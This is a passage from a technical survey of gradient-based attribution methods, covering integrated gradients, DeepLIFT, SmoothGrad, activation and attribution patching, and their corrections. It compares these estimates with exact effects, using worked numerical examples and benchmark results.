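| Function | Input | Drop from separate removal | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (2, 3) | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (3, 2) | 1, −2 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

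For x₁x₂ and min(1, x₁ + x₂), gradient times input exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature separately, and averaging the gradients makes the prediction wrong. The average still explains better where the output of min(1, x₁ + x₂) came from, because it assigns credit to two features that can each substitute for the other.

Averaging doesn't change the estimates for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and min(x₁, x₂). Both functions scale in proportion to their inputs, like the ReLU networks without biases described earlier, so the gradient is the same everywhere between the input and zero. The estimate for x₁ in ReLU(x₁ − x₂) therefore remains 3, although the exact drop is 1.

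Shapley values would give each feature in min(x₁, x₂) a score of ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

### Dependence on the path

The straight line is only one path from the baseline to the input. For x₁x₂, if x₁ rises from 0 to 2 while x₂ is still 0, the output stays at 0, so x₁ gets no credit, and x₂ gets all 6 when it then rises to 3. In the opposite order, x₁ gets all 6. Every path gives the correct total, so completeness does not determine which one to use.

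Economists faced the same problem when dividing the cost of a project among its participants, and the straight line corresponds to their *Aumann–Shapley* rule. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line partly on grounds of symmetry, which requires that two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. They presented it as the only path that guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four other sets of conditions that only this method satisfies in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

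Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of path from the division of credit along it. They prove that under certain conditions, including completeness and linearity in the model, a fixed path leaves only one possible division. The theorem does not rule out IDGI, a method described in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), because IDGI divides each small change in output in proportion to the squared gradients, which breaks linearity. If two features move equally and have gradients of 3 and 1, integrated gradients gives them 75% and 25% of the change, while IDGI gives them 90% and 10%.

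A straight path can also pass through points unlike any real input. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a darker version of the photograph, which may be harmless, but the midpoint between two word vectors usually doesn't correspond to any word. The network was never trained to handle such points, yet its gradients there count as much in the average as those near the real input.

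Many newer methods therefore change the path. According to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the features with small gradients, Blur Integrated Gradients gradually sharpens a blurred image, and others use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. That paper's own method builds up the image from its main structural components. *FRInGe* (2026) first chooses how the predicted probabilities should change along the path, then finds images that produce those changes.

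Zhang, Lin and colleagues object to letting the gradients of the model under study determine the path. They train a separate generative model that turns random noise into images, and run it backward from the image to find the path. In their idealized theory, each path is again a straight line, but its starting point depends on the image. Refining the generative model made the scores more stable across training runs. The method was competitive with other path methods in tests that delete the highest-scoring pixels, but they do not claim that it is better in general.

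*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) also changes the path, but does so to credit inputs that act through other inputs. For example, one gene may control another, but if a model uses only the second, integrated gradients gives the first no credit. Suppose the output equals x₂, and x₂ is known to be 2x₁ plus an independent part. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The causal method gives 2 to x₁, for its influence through x₂, and 1 to x₂, so the total is still 3. On a synthetic test with known causal effects, it matched the accuracy of a causal version of Shapley values and cut the running time from hours to minutes. The score of 2 describes the process that produced the data, since changing x₁ in the model's input while holding x₂ fixed has no effect on the output. Its accuracy therefore depends on the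 assumed causal graph.

### Dependence on the baseline

Changing the baseline changes both the sum of the scores and how it is divided among the inputs. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), a baseline of (1, 1) gives scores of 2 and 3, while a baseline of (0, 0) gives 3 and 3. With a black baseline, black pixels get a score of zero, as they do with gradient times input.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero and no recognisable content. They warn that a near-zero output is not enough, because someone could very slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", and attribution scores computed from that baseline would partly reflect the alteration. Some methods have a baseline their users never chose. According to *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026), ODAM, a method for explaining object detectors, amounts to one step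 of integrated gradients from an internal feature map of zeros, which may not match any particular image.

*Expected gradients* averages the scores over baselines drawn from real data, so they don't depend on a single baseline. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) analyses baselines drawn from the line between the original baseline and the input. If these are spread evenly, the scores sum to the output minus its average along the line. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, that average is 0.75, so x gets a score of 0.25 instead of 1. The score is lower because half of these baselines lie in the flat region, where the output is already the same as at the input.

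Choosing a baseline is much less difficult when both the input and the baseline are real data. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies integrated gradients to two runs of a financial forecast, with the earlier run as the baseline. The goal is then to explain what caused the forecast to change, so nobody has to invent an input that represents absence. The attributions still depend on the path between the two runs.

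### Finite differences in DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT avoids repeated gradients by replacing each unit's slope with a ratio of changes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on the input and on the baseline and record how much every unit changes. In the backward pass, a nonlinear unit with input z and output y then gets the multiplier

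(change in y) / (change in z)

where backpropagation would use dy/dz. The multipliers combine by the usual chain rule, so one backward pass scores every feature. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 takes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is ½, although the slope at −1 is 0, and the score of x is 1, as with integrated gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) are equal whenever x₂ is not negative. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first form and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The discrepancy comes from units with several inputs, where the division of credit depends on how the network groups its calculations.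 Sundararajan and colleagues instead attribute it to the chain rule failing for finite differences, but the formula they use to show this is an identity, because the middle terms cancel. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree in the limit of very small changes to the input.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje also wanted to share credit between inputs that work together. They consider it misleading, for example, to give all the credit for min(x₁, x₂) to the smaller input. Their *RevealCancel* rule separates the positive and negative changes that reach a unit, measures the effect of each with and without the other, and averages the two measurements. Each input of min(x₁, x₂) then gets half the output.

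They tested the RevealCancel rule by erasing up to 20% of the pixels in images of the digit 8 to make a classifier label them as a 3 or a 6. Erasing the pixels chosen by RevealCancel worked best. Integrated gradients gave similar results with 5 and 10 midpoint gradients, and neither was clearly better than gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was rare in this network. RevealCancel's advantage therefore probably came from how it divides credit. A test on artificial DNA supports this explanation. When a sequence had to contain two patterns, integrated gradients and the simpler form of DeepLIFT sometimes missed one of them, and using RevealCancel in the last layers corrected this.

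### SmoothGrad and noise around the input

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, also average gradients, but at random points around the input instead of on a line to a baseline:

smoothed gradient = average of ∇f(x + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" (Smilkov et al., 2017) reduces the speckle in saliency maps by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. In an image classifier, a pixel's derivative fluctuated sharply even when the photograph changed too little for a person to notice, so a local average should be more meaningful than the derivative at a single point. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and the maps changed little when more than 50 copies were averaged.

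The smoothed gradient describes sensitivity near the input. It uses no baseline or displacement, so it does not estimate the effect of removing anything, and it does not correct for flat regions that extend far from the input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never reaches the sloping part below 1, so the smoothed gradient is practically zero. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 0.16, but this value depends mainly on the chosen noise.

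The evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, but they had no ground truth and acknowledged that the sharpening may have other causes. The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these out-of-range samples and adjusts the noise to avoid them.

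## Estimating the effect of swapping activations in language models

Activations from a second prompt are a realistic baseline for a language model because the model produces them in normal use. Activation patching measures the exact effect of swapping them in, and attribution patching estimates that effect from the gradient.

### Two prompts that differ in one name

Nanda explains activation patching with a pair of prompts for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct next word is "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the correct next word is "John". The output score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which is positive on the first prompt and negative on the second.

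The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the second prompt with one activation replaced by the stored one. If the score moves toward its value on the first prompt, that activation carries information about who gave the bag. Repeating the test for every token and layer shows where the model carries this information. In the early layers, only swaps at the giver's name affect the score. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

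Whatever the two prompts have in common stays the same during the swap, so the test can't show how the model recognises names or predicts that a name will come next.

Experimenters can also copy activations in the other direction, from the second prompt into the first, and may get different results. Suppose the model answers correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other, and either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Copying one head's activation from the correct run into the incorrect run then restores the right answer, but copying one in the opposite direction leaves the answer right because the other head still works. If the model needs both heads, copying one activation into the incorrect run doesn't fix the answer, while copying one into the correct run is enough to make it wrong.

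### The pruning score with another baseline

Attribution patching replaces the rerun with a product:

estimate = (a_source − a_run) · ∇f(a_run)

Here a_run is the activation in the run that the experimenter wants to change, and a_source is the stored activation from the other prompt. If a_source is zero, the estimate becomes −∇f(a)·a. Mozer and Smolensky used this score to choose which units to remove, and Molchanov and colleagues used its absolute value to choose which feature maps to remove. Kramár and colleagues credit this use of the Taylor expansion to Nanda, the pruning paper by Molchanov and colleagues, and a 2016 paper by Figurnov and colleagues.

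The baseline affects which components get a high score. A head with a large output on both prompts may matter a great deal for pruning, but its displacement is zero if the two outputs are equal. In the example above, the estimate is exactly zero for every activation before the giver's name, which is correct because swapping any of them changes nothing.

In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the estimates were close to the exact effects for attention head outputs, but poor for the *residual stream* and the first MLP layer. The residual stream is the running total, for each token, of the outputs of all the layers so far. An MLP layer is a block of ordinary neurons that follows an attention layer. Nanda suggests that the first MLP layer mostly re-encodes the identity of the current token. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect a linear estimate to predict the effect of changing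 one into another.

The estimate can also be wrong for the residual stream, because layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. Suppose the stream contains two numbers, one supporting "John" and one supporting "Mary", and normalisation divides both by the length of the pair. The score is the second normalised number minus the first. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) raises the score from −1 to 1, so the exact effect is 2. But a small change to the first number at (1, 0) only changes the length, which normalisation undoes, so the gradient there is (0, 1). The swap changes the numbers by (−1, 1), so the estimate is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1, half the exact effect.

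The output of a single attention head is usually a small part of the residual stream and hardly changes the stream's length, so normalisation causes less error when that output is swapped.

### Connections between components

Researchers can't tell from a component's overall effect which later components use its output. To find out, they patch the connections, or *edges*, between components. Each head or MLP layer reads the residual stream, which is the sum of the outputs of everything before it. Patching the edge from component u to component v changes what v receives from u, while every other component still receives u's original output.

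Because the input of v is a sum, its derivative with respect to u's share is the same as its derivative with respect to the whole input. This gives

edge estimate = (u's output on the other prompt − u's output in this run) · (gradient at v's input)

This takes no more passes than attribution patching of whole components, and each extra edge needs only a dot product. By the chain rule, the estimates for all the edges leaving u, including the one directly to the final output, add up to the estimate for u. The exact effects need not add up this way.

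*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used these estimates to look for *circuits*, the small sets of components and edges that carry out a particular task. Its method, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), averages the absolute value of each edge's estimate over prompt pairs and keeps the edges with the highest averages. The paper compared EAP with ACDC, an earlier automated search that measures each edge's effect by activation patching and removes edges with little effect.

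The test used three tasks for which researchers had already worked out circuits by hand: the task with the two names, completing the description of a Python function, and completing a range of years with a later year. For every possible cut-off, Syed and colleagues counted how many edges of the known circuit each method recovered and how many other edges it wrongly included. EAP did best on two of the tasks and on average. On the remaining task, a version of ACDC that measures damage by KL divergence did better. EAP can't use KL divergence, because the gradient of KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed.

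### Good circuits from weakly correlated estimates

Syed and colleagues then compared the estimates with the exact effects of patching single edges. They did this on the Python task, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP layers. The R² was 0.27, so a fitted straight line accounted for only 27% of the variation.

They inferred from the line's slope of 0.531 that the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects, but the slope doesn't support this. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is √0.27 = 0.52, so the ratio is 1.02, and the estimates and the exact effects varied by almost the same amount. Swapping the axes and refitting the line would also give a slope of about one half.

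The outlying edges are better evidence of overestimation. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of each of these edges from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. The effect levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the final change.

Estimates can identify a circuit if they rank its edges above the rest. Suppose five edges in a circuit each have an exact effect of 1, and five edges outside it have no effect. If the estimates are 0.4 for four of the circuit's edges, 3.4 for the fifth and 0 for the others, R² is only 0.26, but every edge in the circuit still ranks above every edge outside it.

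The comparison with ACDC also tested more than the approximation. ACDC removes edges one after another and measures each in a network that has already lost some, while EAP scores all edges in the intact network. Both methods were judged on whether they recovered circuits that people had identified, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect, rather than on whether they reproduced exact effects.

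An inaccurate estimate can even agree better with such a circuit. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when another head fails, so swapping that head's activation has little final effect. Because this compensation is strongly nonlinear, the gradient at the starting point can still give the head a large estimate. People studying the circuit may well want to include that head.

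On the Python task, applying ACDC's exact measurements to the edges that EAP had kept recovered the circuit better than using EAP alone.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues focused on important components that attribution patching misses. An overestimate does little harm if researchers rerun the model for the top-ranked components, because they will then see the mistake. But researchers following this procedure never check a component whose estimate is near zero.

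Many of the missed components were the queries and keys of attention heads. A head scores each token it can attend to by comparing that token's *key* with the current token's *query*. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' *values*. A query or key therefore affects the output only through the softmax, which is nearly flat when one token has almost all the weight.

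Suppose a head can attend to two tokens with scores of 6 and 0. The first token's weight is 0.9975, and the slope of that weight with respect to the first score is 0.0025. On the other prompt, the first token's key would give a score of −2.

| | Change in the first token's weight |
|---|---|
| Exact | −0.878 |
| Estimate, slope at a score of 6 | −0.020 |
| Estimate, slope at a score of −2 | −0.840 |

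Swapping in the new key moves nearly all the attention to the second token, but the estimate is 45 times too small. The last row shows that the estimate is fairly accurate when the same pair of prompts is swapped in the other direction, because the softmax is not saturated at −2.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network:

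estimate = (new weights − old weights) · (gradient at the attention weights)

If the first token's value adds 5 to the output score when it gets all the attention and the second token's value adds nothing, the exact effect is 5 × (−0.878) ≈ −4.4. The corrected estimate is also −4.4, while the ordinary estimate is −0.1. In a real model, the corrected estimate still has some error because of the layers after the attention weights.

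Recomputing the weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues found a way to do it in time proportional to the square, like ordinary attention. Correcting the estimates for all the queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, by adding to the final residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can make the component look unimportant. For example, a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5 give a total of 0.5. If nonlinearity makes the estimated indirect effect 10% too large, at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

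*GradDrop*, the second correction by Kramár and colleagues, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a model with L layers, it divides their sum by L − 1, because the estimate is always zero when the component's own layer is blocked.

Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and all of the indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect, 5. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.05. The corrected score is (5 + 22 × 0.05)/23 = 0.27. This is about half the exact effect but five times the original estimate, which may be enough to get the component checked.

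Kramár and colleagues tested whether cancellation explained the misses by dividing each component's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects cancel much of the direct one. Of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected in one test, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 for components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled, though two indirect effects might have.

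### What the corrections gained

Kramár and colleagues combined both corrections in a method called AtP\* and tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest exact effects, including the passes needed to confirm them. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than patching components one at a time, in blocks or in random subsets, and the corrections reduced the number further.

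For attention components, most of the gain came from recomputing the softmax. In one test, Pythia-12B had to name the country a city is in, and the second prompt replaced Barcelona with Beijing. Many of the components that plain attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights. GradDrop mainly corrected the low rankings of a few neurons with large effects.

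GradDrop is harder to justify when researchers average over many prompts. Effects that cancel on one pair of prompts often do not cancel on another, so averaging already reduces the problem, and GradDrop's extra backward passes add noticeable computation. On a summary measure of total computation, the method did worse with GradDrop added than with the softmax correction alone.

The tests measured the log-probability of the right answer, which made them fairly demanding in one respect. Using a logit difference instead would have removed the curvature of the final softmax and might have made the estimates more accurate. The estimates were only somewhat less effective for two unrelated passages than for carefully matched prompts.

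No correction guarantees that the approximation finds every important component. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the components outside the top group. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. They use these differences to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, an upper limit on the effect of any component they missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up.

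### Other changes to the backward pass

EAP-IG applies integrated gradients to edges. It averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, so it needs several backward passes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that EAP-IG with a single step does not reduce to ordinary EAP. With one step, the version that interpolates between the two inputs takes its gradient at the prompt that ordinary EAP doesn't use. In the softmax example, using one prompt or the other would give −0.84 or −0.02.

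Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass but replace the gradient with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation. Their main rules are simple changes to the derivative:

- For layer normalisation, treat the size that it divides by as a constant.
- For the smooth functions GELU and SiLU, use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.
- Where two signals that depend on the same input are multiplied, halve the result.

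In the earlier example with (1, 0) and (0, 1), holding the length constant makes the gradient (−1, 1). The estimate is then 2, which is exact because both states have the same length.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the task with two names. The table gives each method's correlation with the exact effects for five of their eight models.

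| Model | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
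| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The gains were largest for the residual stream and the MLP outputs, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. The increase from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large is probably due in large part to the first MLP layer, since one badly estimated component with a very large effect can greatly lower a correlation. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP's estimates were better than attribution patching's but still not good.

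*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes GIM, which has a different goal. Edin and colleagues start with an attention head that gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each and a third token no weight. The first two tokens have a value of 1 and the third has a value of 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two attention scores leaves the output at 1, because the softmax moves the freed weight to the other token. They call this effect *attention self-repair*. The output drops to 0 only if both scores are removed.

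Their formula for the gradient shows the same thing. If sⱼ is the weight of token j and gⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, the gradient for the token's attention score is

sⱼ Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other tokens. Tokens that contribute equally have equal g's, so their terms vanish. Terms for tokens with different contributions remain, but they are tiny if those tokens have little weight.

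A near-zero gradient therefore correctly estimates the effect of changing one score. Exact patching also gives an effect near zero here, unlike in the saturated example of Kramár and colleagues. GIM is instead meant to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. During the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a higher *temperature*, which divides all the scores by a constant and spreads the weights more evenly. With scores of 6, 6 and 0, doubling the temperature raises the third token's weight from 0.001 to 0.024, so the terms that compare it with the other two are no longer close to zero. Edin and colleagues chose this change because, in experiments, it approximated joint removal well and gave good explanations.

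GIM also holds the size in layer normalisation constant and halves the gradient at multiplications. Edin and colleagues justify the halving with an example in which a model computes a query of 4X and a key of 5X from an input X. When X = 3, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180, so setting X to zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient is 120, which gives an estimated drop of 120 × 3 = 360. This is twice the true drop because the calculation counts the change once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct value of 180.

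However, halving the estimate only works for a baseline of zero, and patching usually takes its baseline from another prompt. If X changes from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, from 180 to 80. The ordinary estimate of the drop is 120 and the halved one is 60, so halving doubles the error from 20 to 40.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on the same models and prompts. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification (choosing which of two names completes a sentence), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

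Each method ranks the components or edges. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones, from 0.1% to 100% of the total in ten steps, and patches everything else with values from a second prompt. At each size it calculates

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means that every component has been patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

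Two scores summarise the curve. *CPR* is the area under it, so higher is better. *CMD* is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that work against the right answer.

In the comparison by Edin and colleagues, a random ranking of edges had an average CPR of 0.27, close to the 0.25 a method would get if keeping half the edges recovered none of the model's performance and keeping all of them recovered all of it. UGS, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, scored 0.97 for GPT-2 and 0.98 for Qwen-2.5 on the task with names, and 1.17 for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

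Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to keep did best. Edin and colleagues reported in 2025 that GIM had achieved the best results so far. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested RelP on Llama 3.1 using CMD and concluded that RelP also works well for edges between large components.

According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the edge version of its method was first on the official leaderboard in September 2026, with an average score of 5.6, apparently for CPR. The method learns its scores through training rather than using first-order estimates. Its rankings differed from those of older methods mainly on MLP layers.

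A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits, averaged over their sizes, favoured the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model. Such circuits include the parts of the model that favour the answer and leave out those that oppose it. They would have a CMD of at least 4.6, because the average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1. They may be excellent for locating what supports an answer, but they reproduce the model's behaviour poorly.

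*Whose Effect Is It?* discusses a study in which swapping one learned direction within an activation had 109.8% of the effect of swapping the whole activation. To first order, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the rest has an opposite effect. A larger effect is not by itself evidence that the part represents a concept more cleanly.

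The benchmark is also an indirect test of attribution patching as an approximation, because it patches all the edges outside a circuit together, whereas attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each one alone. Even a method that estimated each separate effect perfectly could choose poor circuits when edges can substitute for each other.

### A robot model where the estimates fail

In October 2026, two papers compared the estimates with exact effects in networks other than ordinary language models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instructions by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as left and right, naming objects that were not there, or deleting the text. Then they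 patched the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Neither correlation for π0.5 was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.45). These p-values imply that only about 60 pairs of estimates and exact effects were compared, which is too few to rule out a weak relationship but enough to make a strong one very unlikely.

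Some of the estimates for π0.5 had the wrong sign. When the directions in the instruction were reversed, patching four of the layers had exact effects of about −0.05 to −0.35, but the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013. Excluding the reversed instructions raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251, which was still not significant, and hardly changed the Pearson correlation.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers, or that reversing a direction crosses a threshold. The squared-error output measure might also contribute, because its gradient shrinks as predictions approach their targets. But the estimates for GR00T N1.7 were accurate with the same kind of measure, so it can't be the whole explanation. The two models also differ in how instructions reach the movement generator, and the experiment does not show which difference matters.

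### A fly network where the baseline decides

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested edge attribution patching on flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring is based on a map of the real neurons. Flyvis has only 604 classes of connections, so Dhawan could measure the exact effect of replacing each one. Dhawan used ten trained versions of the model and two measures of the motion they detected, one for an ordinary moving pattern and one for a pattern that makes the models detect motion in reverse.

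Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with zero, its average over other films, or the signal from the other pattern. The table compares estimates built for each replacement with estimates built for zero. The motion columns give the Spearman correlation over all 604 classes, and the last column gives the share of the 20 most important classes that were also in the estimates' top 20.

| Exact replacement | Replacement assumed by the estimate | Ordinary motion | Reversed motion | Top 20 found |
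|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 50.0% |
| Average | Zero | 0.190 | 0.062 | 48.5% |
| Average | Average | 0.884 | 0.860 | 65.5% |
| Other pattern | Zero | 0.279 | −0.033 | 48.0% |
| Other pattern | Other pattern | 0.813 | 0.762 | 57.0% |

For ordinary motion, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.88 when the estimate assumed that signals were replaced with their average, as in Dhawan's measurements, rather than with zero. The first figure was low because the estimate was for a different replacement, not because the linear approximation failed. If a connection always carries a signal of 10, replacing that signal with zero may have a large effect, but replacing it with its average changes nothing.

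The mismatch harmed the search for important connections much less. The estimates' score for separating the 20 most important classes from the rest rose only from 0.933 to 0.970, on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement was about the order of the many other connections, and Dhawan warns that the order of those with effects near zero is partly numerical noise.

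Integrated gradients did worse than the first-order estimate on the same test, with correlations of 0.565 and 0.385 even with the matching average as its baseline. Dhawan's version changed all 604 classes together along its path, while the exact measurements replaced one class at a time.

Measuring the effects of single connections accurately did not produce small circuits either. Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the model still reproduced its response to at least six of eight short films. Passing this test required a median of 320 of the 604 classes when they were ranked by exact effect, and all 604 when they were ranked by edge attribution patching.

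## Measuring and correcting the error with second derivatives

For a small displacement d, most of the error in a first-order estimate usually comes from the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½dᵀHd. Zhang and Wang calculate this term for individual components of language models, both to flag unreliable estimates and to correct them:

corrected estimate = ∇f(a)·d + ½dᵀHd

The correction leaves out the cubic and higher terms. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance along the displacement, these terms add up to at most L|d|³/6, where |d| is the length of the displacement. Halving the displacement reduces this bound to an eighth.

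### Using the Hessian without building it

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B holds 4,096 numbers for each token, so its Hessian at one token has nearly 17 million entries. But the correction needs only the single number dᵀHd, and *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1993) shows how to compute Hd without building H.

Hd describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves in the direction d. Subtracting the gradients at two nearby points and dividing by the step size approximates Hd, but subtracting nearly identical gradients magnifies rounding errors. Pearlmutter's method instead differentiates the gradient calculation itself, which gives Hd exactly and takes about as much computation as another gradient.

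Modern software computes Hd with two backward passes. The first pass gives the gradient, and the software takes its dot product with d. The second pass differentiates that dot product, which gives Hd.

In the earlier example, f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), setting both variables to zero gives d = (−2, −3). The dot product of the gradient (x₂, x₁) with d is −2x₂ − 3x₁. Its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are −3 and −2, so Hd = (−3, −2). The dot product of Hd with d is 6 + 6 = 12, and half of that is 6. Adding this to the first-order estimate of −12 gives −6, which is the exact change in f.

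### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang compare the size of the correction with the size of the estimate:

reliability score = |dᵀHd| / (2 × |first-order estimate|)

A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the name. A score of 0.1 means the correction would change the estimate by 10%. The table shows the score for the sigmoid, with x going to zero. The last column gives the actual error as a fraction of the first-order estimate, which the score is meant to predict.

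| x | Exact drop | First-order | Corrected | Score | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.210 | 0.370 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.033 | 0.115 | 2.47 | 13.8 |

At x = 2, the score is close to the actual error, and the correction removes nearly all of that error. At x = 5, the function is so flat that its second derivative is also tiny, so the correction recovers less than a fifth of the missing effect, although the score is still high enough to flag the error.

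The score fails completely at a kink like the one in ReLU(x − 1), which the Hessian does not reveal. Zhang and Wang assume a smooth function, and the language models they tested use smooth activation functions. They checked their bound on the remaining error by estimating L from three points along each path. The bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can easily miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest, which may explain some of the cases where the bound failed.

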